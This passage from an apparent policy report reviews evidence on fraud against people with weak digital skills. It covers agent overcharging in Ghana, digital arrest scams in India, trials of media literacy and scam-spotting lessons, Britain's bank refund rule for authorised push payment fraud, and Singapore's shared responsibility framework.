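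This is good evidence that ignorance exposes people to exploitation, because the researchers changed what people knew and measured what agents then charged. Many agents may have stopped overcharging before anyone challenged them, since they knew their customers had the information and most cared about their reputation. The study therefore does not show that customers became better at catching cheats. Teaching people about phone fraud may achieve much less because, unlike an agent, a fraudster calling from an unknown number has no shop in the village or licence to lose.

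Poor information explains only part of the overcharging. An earlier draft paper, *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (Annan, 2021), matched customers and agents at random and found that women were 89% to 96% more likely than men to be victims. Differences in power and in beliefs about gender seem to have played a part.

More competition among agents also reduces overcharging, even without customer education. In another Ghanaian experiment, researchers added one or three new agents to some villages and none to others. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* reports that misconduct fell by 50%.

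### Digital arrests in India

India's home ministry reported more than 21,900 complaints of digital arrest between January and August 2026, involving ₹6.47 billion (roughly $70 million), according to Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). That is about ₹295,000 (a little over $3,000) per complaint.

Digital arrests account for a small part of India's cyber fraud. Indians lost ₹228 billion (about $2.7 billion) to cyber fraud in 2024, three times as much as the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026). People made 1.27 million complaints and lost ₹102 billion in six months, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam's *12.71 Lakh Cyber Fraud Complaints in 6 Months* (July 2026). At that rate, losses in 2026 would be slightly below those of 2024. The average loss was about ₹80,000 per complaint, so a digital arrest costs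 nearly four times as much as the average cyber fraud.

Digital arrest scams accounted for nearly 8% of the money Indians lost to cyber fraud over six years, according to *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* (Sharma, 2026). The monthly figures for 2026 suggest a share nearer 5%, though the two counts cover slightly different months.

Official figures on victims show a difference by age but do not record education or digital skill. ANI's *Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that in 2025 older people made 103,488 complaints about financial cyber fraud and lost ₹40 billion, or about ₹387,000 per complaint. Women of all ages made 463,114 complaints and lost about ₹81,000 per complaint. Older women may be counted in both groups. As in the United States, older people report much larger losses, and savings are again a likely reason.

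Educated professionals are among the victims. A retired scientist lost ₹12.5 million, more than 40 times the average for a digital-arrest complaint, and police arrested 11 people over the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired scientist loses ₹1.25 cr to digital arrest scam; 11 held* (2026). A scientific education therefore does not reliably prevent this fraud, but one case cannot show whether educated people are more or less likely to fall for it. Newspapers are also more likely to report a scientist's large loss than a labourer's lost wages.

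A digital arrest also requires some digital skill from the victim, who often has to manage a long video call and a bank transfer. Someone who has never done either is harder to rob this way, at least without help.

### Safeguards and their effects

Posting prices is a simple safeguard against overcharging, but customers cannot count on seeing them. In Uganda, researchers posing as customers found price lists at 58% of agents, and only 4% of agents told them the fee aloud. In Nigeria, nearly a third of people who used agents said they had paid too much. Nigerian providers do not restrict agents' fees, so there are no official prices to post, and customers could compare a charge only with what they expected.

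India changed its payment system to prevent the UPI request fraud. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, first capped requests between private individuals at ₹2,000, then ended them in October 2025. This protects people whether or not they know what a PIN is for, but it doesn't correct the misunderstanding. A fraudster can still send a barcode and say that scanning it will bring in money. The national totals combine many kinds of fraud, so they don't measure how much the change helped.

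Asking customers to confirm a payment protects against mistakes more than against deception. Most users in Kenya (89%) and Uganda (81%) said they had to complete an extra step before sending money to a new number. This step lets someone who notices a wrong digit cancel the payment, but a person who believes they are returning a stranger's money will confirm it.

Delaying large transfers to new recipients could do more, especially against digital arrests, because it gives the victim time to calm down and ask someone else. This is an argument rather than a measured result. A caller who can keep a victim on the line for days can outlast a short delay, and delays would also hold up urgent payments, such as hospital bills.

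India also runs a fraud reporting system, with a telephone hotline, that asks banks to block stolen money before thieves withdraw it. Since 2021, it has saved ₹112 billion across 3.28 million complaints, according to Mehta (2026), in *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud*. Fraud over the same period exceeded ₹550 billion, according to Ranjan (2026), in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*. The system stopped about 20% of the money, or 17% if the fraud total excludes the money saved. The FBI's rate is much higher, but it counts only cases in which the FBI asked banks to freeze the money.

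Blocking the money is only the first step towards returning it. The head of India's human rights commission said victims struggle to recover even part of their loss, because the legal process is long, costly and distressing (IANS's *NHRC Chief Calls for Action Against Digital Arrest Scams* (2026)). A hotline helps only people who quickly realise they have been talking to a fraudster and know whom to call. The authorities have also blocked more than 1.5 million SIM cards, which reduces people's exposure to fraud without requiring them to do anything, although fraudsters can get new ones. In July 2026 the government was considering a separate law against digital arrests.

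### Losses and benefits for poor households

Mobile money lets people without a bank save, pay bills and receive help from relatives who live far away. In early research, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that it had lifted 2% of Kenyans out of poverty, according to Sommer, Nsengumuremyi and colleagues (2025).

Average losses to fraud look small by comparison. Averaged over everyone surveyed, including those who lost nothing, fraud cost $5.54 per user a year in Uganda, or about 0.5% of a typical household's yearly income, and $9.08 in Kenya. These averages are probably a little too high, because the surveys included too many city dwellers, who lost money more often. For most poor households, then, the benefits very likely exceed the losses from fraud. But 9% of Ugandan users lost money that year, and few of them got any of it back.

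These services can also hurt people without fraud. Many customers borrow through their phones, and 48% of the Kenyans who used phone loans or similar credit had cut back on food to repay it. Mwakilishi's *Only Two in Ten Kenyan Adults Meet Financial Health Standard, Survey Shows* (2025) reports that the share of Kenyan adults in good financial health fell from 39.4% in 2016 to 18.3% in 2024, while digital finance was spreading. The pandemic and rising prices also affected Kenyans in those years, so the decline does not show that mobile money made people poorer, but it is a reason not to assume that the early gains have continued.

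Fraud harms people partly by making them afraid to use services that would benefit them. Kubilay and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of self-employed Kenyans said they limited their use of digital finance for this reason. In Ghana, customers who received information about fees and reporting used mobile money more, saved more in their wallets, and were less likely to face an unexpected expense they could not cover. The information had no measurable effect on poverty.

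## Trials of training people to spot deception

In Ghana, telling customers the official fees may have worked mainly by changing how agents behaved. But a course on false news or fraud helps only if it changes how people judge what they receive.

Researchers have rarely tested whether training helps people spot deception. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) cites a count of only 16 randomised trials of media literacy training, which teaches people to judge news and other media. The same count included 56 studies of debunking, or correcting a false story after people have seen it. There is even less evidence from poorer countries. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 statement by the American Psychological Association, adds that trials that find no effect may remain unpublished,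 so training may look more effective than it is.

### How caution can look like skill

In a typical trial, researchers assign people at random to take a lesson or not. Those who don't take it often get a lesson on something unrelated, so that both groups spend the same time with the researchers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so any later difference between them probably comes from the lesson. Everyone then judges a set of test items, such as headlines or emails, some true and some false. Some trials test people again weeks later to see whether the effect lasts.

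The results depend heavily on whether researchers count true items as well as false ones. Suppose a class believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. One lesson only warns students that the internet is full of lies, and it lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. Another teaches them to tell true headlines from false ones, and it lowers only their belief in the false ones.

| | Before | After the warning | After the better lesson |
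|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| False headlines believed | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Discernment (the gap) | 30 points | 30 points | 50 points |
| Correct answers if half the headlines are false | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Correct answers if 80% of the headlines are false | 62% | 74% | 78% |

The warning has made people more cautious about headlines in general without making them better at telling true ones from false ones. But a researcher who reported only how many false headlines people rejected would see the same rise, from 60% to 80%, after either lesson. A test made up mostly of false headlines would also make the warning look successful.

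Making people more cautious in general can do more harm than good when most of what they see is true. Moore and Hancock cite an estimate that about 99% of the news Americans encounter is not false, although it counts as false only what fact-checkers have identified. If 990 of 1,000 headlines are true, the warning in the example prevents two mistakes about false headlines but causes 198 new mistakes about true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if believing a false headline is much worse than doubting a true one.

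### Courses on false news

The shortest kind of training is a list of tips. In 2020 Andrew Guess and co-authors published tests of such tips in the United States and India. Ayesha Ali and Ihsan Ayyub Qazi showed an educational video to people in Pakistani cities and gave some of them personal feedback on their past responses to false news. Moore and Hancock evaluated MediaWise for Seniors, a one-hour online course for older Americans run by a non-profit journalism organisation.

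Two more trials took place in Bihar, a poor state in northern India. In the first, described in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020), interviewers gave people a lesson of 45 to 60 minutes at home in the city of Gaya during the 2019 election. For the second, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues later worked with the state government on a course of several classroom sessions about false health claims.

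| Training | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States | National sample | Discernment up 26.5%, still measurable several weeks later |
| Tips, India | Highly educated online sample | Discernment up 17.5%, no longer measurable several weeks later |
| Tips, India | Representative sample of a largely rural area | No effect |
| Video, Pakistan | City dwellers with low digital literacy | No significant effect from the video alone; with personal feedback, 0.14 standard deviations better at identifying false news |
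| One-hour online course, United States (Moore and Hancock) | 143 older people who took it, 238 who did not | From 64% to 85% correct, against 55% to 57% without the course; tested immediately |
| One home lesson, Bihar (Badrinathan) | 1,224 adults | No average effect two weeks later |
| School course, Bihar (Amar and colleagues) | Over 12,000 students in 583 villages | Better discernment, still present four months later |

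The MediaWise result looks the most impressive. People who took the course became much better at recognising true headlines (from 52% to 88%) and a little better at recognising false ones (from 75% to 82%), which general caution can't explain. The course taught "lateral reading", which means opening a new tab to see what other sources say about a claim. People said they had looked up 4% of the headlines before the course and 71% afterwards, so they may have learned to check headlines rather than judge them on sight. That is a useful habit, but people are more likely to do it in a survey just after the course than a month later while scrolling through Facebook.

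The MediaWise study was also not a randomised trial. The people who took the course had chosen to, and Moore and Hancock counted only those who finished it and answered both surveys. The comparison group came from a survey company and started nine percentage points behind. When Moore and Hancock used only the 80 people in that group who said they would like to take the course, the results were similar. This partly addresses the difference in motivation, but saying you would like to take a course requires much less motivation than completing it.

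*Can digital literacy improve older adults’ resilience to misinformation?* (Moore, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a better experiment, which would have 1,600 participants, test them a second time a week after the course, and record which websites they visit. A journal accepted the plan in September 2024, before the experiment, so the results should be published even if they show no effect. The researchers do not seem to have published any results yet.

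People who read the tips rated both mainstream and false headlines as less accurate, but the drop was larger for false headlines, so discernment improved. The balance may be worse on other subjects. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024), a trial of similar tips with American adults, reports more doubt about both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. A patient could be worse off if the tips led them to doubt sound advice about screening.

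In Badrinathan's lesson, interviewers showed people how to do a reverse image search and use a fact-checking website, then went through four false political stories one by one. Immediately afterwards, fewer than 5% of people believed the corrected stories that the interviewers asked about. But two weeks later, when shown new stories, they identified no more false ones than people who had received a lesson about plastic pollution. The main measure was how many of 12 false stories people rejected, so even becoming more skeptical of all stories would have counted as an improvement.

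The average combines opposite effects in two groups. On false stories that favoured the BJP, India's ruling party, the lesson helped people who did not support the party to identify 0.28 more stories, while BJP supporters identified 0.14 fewer. Badrinathan suggests that the corrections provoked party loyalty in the middle of an election. There was also little room to improve, because people rejected about ten of the 12 false stories on average. On these stories, people in the untrained group with higher digital literacy did worse, which fits poorly with the idea that people believe false stories because they lack such skills.

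The school course in Bihar is the best evidence that training can work among people with little education and digital experience. Amar and colleagues analyzed every student offered the course, whether or not they attended, so the result does not come only from the most motivated students. The students also changed their health preferences. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that their households benefited too, which matters because it is hard to get adults into a classroom.

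The school course may have worked where Badrinathan's lesson did not because it ran for several sessions rather than an hour. Most media literacy programmes consist of one session, according to SSRC, an American social science organisation. But Badrinathan's lesson also taught adults about politics during an election, while the school course taught teenagers about health with the state government's backing. Any of these differences could explain the results. To test whether length matters, a trial would need to randomly assign similar people to one session or several.

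Games are another popular form of training. In Bad News, players learn the tricks of spreading false stories by playing someone who does it. Early studies found that players became better at recognising unreliable posts without losing trust in real news. However, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game helped people tell true from fake Indian headlines. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (2025) reports more favourable results for a different game, tested on three American samples, though the findings from the first two did not fully agree.

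A Hungarian trial offers some evidence that training can make people doubt false news without making them doubt all news. In *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024), researchers encouraged people to see themselves as their family's expert on false news. Four weeks later, these people believed false political stories less than the comparison group did, and believed true ones just as much. The effect was small, and one of the paper's two statistical methods did not support an overall improvement in telling true stories from false ones.

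### Lessons on scams

Training against scams has a clearer purpose than training against false news, since spotting a single scam can protect someone's savings. In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) tested two short lessons at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 106 young adults, mostly students, and 108 older adults with an average age of 70. Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams, before the lesson and another 24 after it.

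One group read a list of warning signs: a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency, and requests to click on a link or give sensitive information. A second group read the same list and then practised by clicking on the warning signs in three scam emails. A third group had no lesson. The table gives the share of emails that each group judged correctly.

| Group | Scam emails, before and after | Genuine emails, before and after |
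|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 70%, 67% | 65%, 63% |
| Reading only | 74%, 80% | 60%, 54% |
| Reading and practice | 70%, 81% | 59%, 46% |

After the practice lesson, people lost slightly more accuracy on genuine emails than they gained on scams, and their overall accuracy went from 64.5% to 63.5%. By the end they were wrong about more than half of the genuine emails. Testing only on scams would have made the lesson look like a success. Using a standard statistical measure, Alberts and colleagues found that neither lesson improved people's ability to tell scams from genuine emails, and that both made people more inclined to answer "scam". Young and older adults did not differ reliably in either that ability or that inclination.

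The lessons also made people more confident. After the practice lesson, the more certain people were about a genuine email, the more likely they were to be wrong about it. This could be a problem outside the laboratory, because confident people have less reason to check with anyone else.

Alberts and colleagues still think the lessons are useful. They compare a scam email to a weapon in airport luggage, where missing one is far worse than searching a harmless bag. This is a fair argument for caution about messages that ask for money or passwords. But searching a bag shows whether it holds a weapon, whereas a person who deletes a genuine fraud alert never finds out that it was real. Caution does little harm if it leads people to call the bank on a number they already have, but it may do a lot of harm if they stop reading what the bank sends.

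This distinction may also explain why the UCLA lessons and the MediaWise course had different results. The UCLA lessons taught people to recognise scams by their appearance and then asked for a judgement. MediaWise taught people to look for outside evidence, and they did so during the test. Criminals can remove warning signs from a message, for example by correcting the spelling, but they find it harder to control what the victim will see on the bank's own website. No trial has compared the two kinds of lesson directly.

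When Kubilay and colleagues gave some of their Kenyan participants common tips on spotting scam texts, the result was similar to UCLA's. Those participants caught more scams but also wrongly rejected more genuine messages, and they did not become significantly better at telling the two apart. According to Alberts and colleagues, an earlier trial by Robb and Wendel found that people who practised on real examples labelled more scams correctly. General caution would also produce that result, so it isn't enough to show that they became better judges.

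### Who gains, and for how long

The tips helped the highly educated Indian sample but not the rural one, where few people used social media. A list of tips may be useful only to people who already know how to follow it. The advice to "check the source", for example, is of little use to somebody who cannot open a browser. In Pakistan, people with low digital literacy improved when they received feedback on their own mistakes, and the students in Bihar improved after several sessions with a teacher. People with weak skills can evidently learn, but they seem to need more help than most courses give.

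Intensive help can also raise basic skills among older people. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* (2025) describes a programme in Singapore that taught 138 people aged 55 and over, many of them poor, at home for about three months. Their digital literacy scores changed significantly, but this does not show that they became harder to deceive.

The best summary for older people in general is *Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection* (Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues, 2026), a review from Lancaster University in Britain. It covers 16 studies of people aged 50 and over, including the MediaWise study, and finds some benefit in 15 of them. That count makes the results look better than they are, because the reviewers included any improvement in detection, thinking or behaviour. One of the 15 studies tested a reminder to think about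 accuracy, after which people engaged less with both true and false posts.

Six of the ten studies that compared age groups found that older people were worse than younger people at spotting false information or improved less. The game Bad News helped older players less, perhaps because its designers made it for players aged 15 to 35. A course in Spain made older people better at recognising true headlines but did little to help them spot false ones, and it raised their confidence more than their accuracy justified. Many also dropped out. In some British and German tests, correcting a false claim increased older people's belief in it.

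The review also shows that researchers know little about the people who may need help most. Few studies looked separately at people over 70, and Barnett and colleagues warn that recruiting online leaves out some of the most vulnerable. The older adults in the UCLA study came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, so they probably had better digital skills than most people their age. Badrinathan's interviewers went door to door but accepted only people who had their own phone, six months of internet access and WhatsApp, and only 20% of households had anyone who qualified.

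People who signed up for the MediaWise course were better at judging headlines than the comparison group before they took it. People who believe they would never fall for a scam have little reason to sign up for a lesson on scams. If courses mostly attract people who are already careful, even a course that works may prevent few losses.

The effects of training seem to fade, though not always. The benefit of the tips lasted for weeks in the United States but disappeared in India. In an Australian study of corrections, people aged 50 to 64 retained what they had learned better than people over 65, especially after three weeks. Barnett and colleagues also cite a trial in which Bad News still helped people of all ages a week later, but their table shows that the trial had only five participants aged 50 or over. More encouragingly, Moore and Hancock describe another game after which players' extra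 doubt about true news was gone within a week, while their extra doubt about false news remained. If this is common, testing people immediately could make training look worse than it is.

Some researchers doubt that lack of skill is the main problem. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined studies of 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news. They were slightly too sceptical of true news rather than too trusting of false news. The paper suggests working on people's motivation, or on the places where they see news, instead of teaching them to spot fakes. But the studies asked people to judge accuracy, which hardly ever happens on Facebook, and an average across 40 countries is weak evidence about the least skilled people. The studies also tested only news, and a fraudster talking to a particular victim can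 be much more convincing than a headline.

### Who should carry the burden

The case for training is strongest where nobody else can step in. A bank does not hear the phone call in which a stranger asks for a password. A platform cannot read an encrypted message, so only the recipient can judge what it says. Badrinathan argues that encryption leaves checking to users, which slightly overstates the point because WhatsApp can limit forwarding without reading messages. People can also use the same skills across apps. A course can reach many people cheaply, and some people want to be able to decide for themselves.

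Even a modest improvement is worth having. If somebody meets 50 convincing fraud attempts a year and falls for 5% of them, a course that halves that rate would cut the number they fall for from 2.5 to 1.25 a year on average. But none of the trials above measured money lost to fraud, so nobody knows whether any of these courses comes close to that effect.

The same example shows the limits of relying on training. If each attempt is independent, the course lowers a person's chance of falling for at least one in the year only from 92% to 72%. To avoid being deceived, they have to spot every attempt, including those that come when they are ill, rushed or frightened. Halving the number of attempts would reduce expected losses as much as the course does, and would also protect people who never took it.

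Critics also object that training places responsibility on users. Facebook told activists in Myanmar that its users lacked digital literacy while it employed hardly anyone who could read Burmese. A company that offers a course can point to it when something goes wrong, and a victim who has taken one may be more ashamed to report a loss or find it harder to get a refund. These risks come from how institutions use training and are not evidence that it fails. A bank can teach its customers and still refund them. But a course is usually cheaper than redesigning a product, which tempts companies to offer the course instead.

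Companies could also make the customer's task easier by making their genuine messages look less like scams. Kubilay and colleagues found some evidence that people misjudge genuine messages more often when they look like scams. Fraud courses tell people to delete urgent texts with links, so a bank that sends such texts is training its customers to ignore that advice.

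## Britain's bank refund rule and payment checks

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, even if the customer was careless. The refund comes after the loss, so it can help people who would never have recognised the scam. The rule also gives banks a financial reason to stop fraudulent payments.

### Why bank transfers had less protection than cards

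When a thief uses a stolen card number, the customer has not authorised the payment, so the law generally requires the bank to refund it. Banks refund almost all such losses, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026*. Card customers can also often get their money back if a shop never delivers. In authorised payment fraud, which British regulators call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the customer sends the money themselves. The bank has followed a genuine instruction, so the rules on stolen cards don't apply.

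Most of this money moves through Faster Payments, which transfers money between British accounts almost immediately. The fraudster may pose as someone the customer means to pay, such as a builder, or may lie about what the payment is for, for example by selling an investment that does not exist. British consumers lost £460 million in these ways in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

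### Name checks, a voluntary code and payment delays

The largest banks began checking payees' names around 2020. The customer types in the payee's name, and the bank says whether it matches the name on the receiving account. After extensions in 2023 and 2024, these checks covered about 99% of Faster Payments. They can expose a criminal who has put a different account number on a real builder's invoice. They help much less when the victim expects to pay a stranger, or when the fraudster has explained in advance why the name will look wrong.

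Refunds began with a voluntary code in May 2019. Banks that signed it promised to refund victims unless an exception applied, such as the customer having ignored a warning. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms refunded 17%, or 48% including TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. A victim's chance of a refund therefore depended heavily on their bank, and few people would have chosen their bank with fraud in mind.

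Since 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to four business days to investigate if they have good reason to suspect fraud. Staff can use that time to talk to the customer. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that this can take several calls, some hours long, and that some customers still refuse to believe they are dealing with a criminal.

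### How the refund rule works

The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) describes the claims process. The victim reports the fraud to their own bank within 13 months of the last payment. That bank has two hours to alert the bank that received the money. The victim's bank then decides whether the claim qualifies, and normally has five business days to pay. It can pause that deadline while it waits for information, but must close the claim within 35 business days.

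After refunding the customer, the sending bank can reclaim half of the refund from the receiving bank. This was the biggest change from the voluntary code, under which the receiving bank generally paid nothing. A fraudster needs an account to collect the money, and the bank that provides it is often best placed to notice that something is wrong.

The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from the refund. If a customer loses £2,000, a bank that applies the full excess refunds £1,900 and recovers £950 of that from the receiving bank. If it waives the excess, the customer gets all £2,000, but the receiving bank still pays only £950.

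Banks need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, although the regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000. In the first year, only 108 otherwise eligible claims exceeded the cap, and banks voluntarily refunded about a third of the money above it. More such claims may follow, because victims of large investment frauds often take a long time to realise what has happened.

The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a seller, such as a complaint that a new kitchen is badly made.

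A bank can refuse a claim if the customer is lying about the fraud or was grossly negligent. The standard of caution requires customers to pay attention to specific warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions about it, and agree to a police report if the bank asks. To refuse a claim because a customer fell short of one of these, the bank must also prove "a significant degree of carelessness". Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), a warning must be specific to the customer, the payment and the kind of scam, so a routine warning that appears with every transfer does not count. Even when the warning was specific, the bank must consider how elaborate the deception was and how much control the fraudster had over the victim.

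### Vulnerable customers and low digital skill

Banks cannot apply the excess or the standard of caution to a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam, although the £85,000 cap still applies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Its guidance includes poor digital skills among the possible causes of vulnerability, according to Forvis Mazars' *FCA guidance on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers*.

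Low digital skill can therefore count, but the bank has to judge in each case how far it led to the fraud. Someone who could not tell a copied bank website from the real one would seem to have a strong case. The case is weaker for someone who rarely uses a computer but lost the money to a dishonest roofer at the front door. The regulator also tells banks that repeatedly falling for the same kind of scam may be a sign of vulnerability, and that they should not mistake it for gross negligence.

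Vulnerable customers made 17% of claims, but the share ranged from 2% to 38% between firms, so some firms probably apply the definition much more generously than others. Being classed as vulnerable is worth at most £100 to most victims, because banks rarely refuse a claim for carelessness. It matters more at one firm, which rejected 28% of claims by value for carelessness.

Frontier Economics compares refund rates between firms, not between customers of different ages or skill levels, so its results don't show whether less skilled victims do as well as others. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because in a January 2025 survey only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and 49% of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. Of those who had not tried, 45% thought it was impossible or did not realise they could. The rule makes recovery depend less on having spotted the scam,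 but victims still need to know that it is worth asking for a refund.

### Refunds and losses since the rule

Three refund rates are in circulation, and they differ mainly in which losses they include. UK Finance is the banks' trade association.

| Source | Share of money refunded | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | 54% before the rule, 65% after | Consumers' confirmed losses through Faster Payments, including many that the rule excludes |
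| Payment Systems Regulator | 88% from October 2024 to March 2026 | Only claims that banks accept as qualifying |
| UK Finance | 61% in 2025 | All authorised payment fraud, including payments abroad and by businesses |

The first row is the best measure of the change because it covers the same kinds of loss before and after. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) compares its 88% with a UK Finance figure of 61% for 2024, but warns that the two figures cover different things. That comparison makes the improvement look much larger than it was. Consumers made about 438,000 claims in the same 18 months. About 301,500 of them qualified, and banks refunded £316 million.

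The share of losses refunded still ranges from 21% to 94% across firms. Some of the variation comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers' losses the rule excludes. But every firm that had followed the voluntary code still refunds a larger share than any firm that had not.

It is less clear whether fraud has fallen. Frontier Economics estimates that in the first year of the rule, losses were 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, and there were about 34,800 fewer scams. But losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

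UK Finance dates a fraud loss from when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it from when the payment took place. One set of cases suggests that victims take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the claims closed in 2025 must concern payments made before the rule. Investment losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), and this rise accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase.

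To compare like with like, Frontier Economics included only scams that victims reported within six months. Its estimate is therefore of little use for judging slow frauds, which are often the ones that take a person's life savings. UK Finance, the trade association, fairly objects that counting by payment date gives an incomplete picture, but its own count is a poor guide to what happened after October 2024. Quick scams have probably cost less since the rule began, while the trend in investment scams is still unknown.

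The rule probably caused part of the fall. The five firms that had received the most stolen money, relative to their size, cut their rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve in the next anyway, and no group of British firms was exempt from the rule to serve as a comparison. Still, several firms said they had invested because of the new liability. One that had not previously signed the code called the liability "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

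Some of the new controls require very little skill from customers. One bank's app now shows whether the bank is calling at that moment, so a customer who opens it does not have to judge how convincing the caller sounds. This feature and better detection of suspicious payments contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams by people posing as the bank.

### Whether refunds make people careless

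Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because somebody else will bear the loss. Many firms predicted that the refund rule would have this effect before it began, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). They particularly objected that customers would lose their refund only if they were grossly negligent.

The regulator says banks have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer took too little care. This is weak evidence that the rule hasn't made customers less careful, since the standard for rejection is so high that some banks never try to meet it, and there are no figures from before the rule for comparison. Low awareness is better evidence, because a rule that most consumers had not heard of can hardly have changed how carefully they paid. The share of claims from people who had claimed before is rising, but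 it was already rising before the rule took effect in October 2024 and has not risen faster since.

The objection may become stronger as more people learn about refunds. Among past scam victims, 53% of those who had been refunded were confident of getting their money back if it happened again, compared with 30% of those who had not. Some banks expect people to become careless first with small purchases, such as trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams of this kind. The rise doesn't show that buyers had become careless, because fraudsters also seem to have split thefts into more payments.

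People have reasons other than money to avoid being deceived. In the survey, only 15% of victims said the scam had no long-term effect, and 49% said they trusted other people less.

False refund claims are a separate risk. At 18 firms, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but a few firms accounted for the whole increase. Banks reject only 0.2% of claims as false, although they say it is hard to prove that a claim is false.

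### Fraud that moves outside the rule

Fraudsters can avoid the new controls by asking for a type of payment the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer organisation Which? reports a sharp increase in fraud between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the rule, so it is weaker evidence that the rule led fraudsters to switch payment types.

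If the rule caused all the growth in foreign scam payments, that growth would offset £39 million of the £73 million fall, which is the upper limit. Such cases rose by only about 8,700 a year, far fewer than the 34,800 scams that disappeared. But victims of displaced fraud are worse off than before in one respect, because their bank does not have to refund them.

Displacement also affects whether the rule is worth its cost. Banks pay about as much in refunds as they did before, since they refund a larger share of smaller losses, but they spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. This changes to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million if the rule is blamed for all the foreign fraud and slow scams are assumed to have fallen as much as quick ones. These estimates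 assume that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, so they understate the benefit if fraud would have grown.

### Blocked payments and unwanted customers

Banks say they now ask more questions and freeze more payments. Nobody knows how many of those payments are genuine, because the banks did not provide comparable figures. The banking ombudsman has received relatively few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the first year. So the checks have not driven people away from using Faster Payments in general.

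Payment checks fall more heavily on some people. One firm said that it concentrates on customers who are "not very tech savvy" and on elderly people with large balances. This protects the customers who could lose the most, but it also means that people with weak digital skills wait longer and answer more questions to spend their own money. Freezing an account can also do harm. One consumer organisation described a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and whose account was frozen.

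Banks could also reduce their risk by dropping customers who seem likely to be deceived. *Implications of the new regime*, by the financial crime consultancy FINTRAIL, raised this worry about older and less technology-savvy people. Frontier Economics concludes that the risk to such customers is limited. Banks do report closing accounts and screening applicants more strictly, but mainly to keep out people who receive stolen money. This conclusion relies largely on what banks say about themselves, and they have little reason to admit turning away vulnerable people.

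### Duties on phone companies and platforms

British banks complain that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. Fraud that starts on online platforms accounts for 69% of cases and 30% of the money lost, while fraud that starts with calls and texts accounts for 12% of cases and 31% of the money. UK Finance wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. The banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but they are right that a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it. Removing it would reduce people's exposure to fraud, which a refund cannot do directly.

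Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, puts duties on phone companies as well as banks. It covers cases where a victim types login details into a fake website and a thief then uses them to take money. If the bank neglected one of its duties, such as sending immediate payment alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed, for example by not filtering out texts with known malicious links, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework does not cover victims who make the payment themselves, as in most romance and investment scams.

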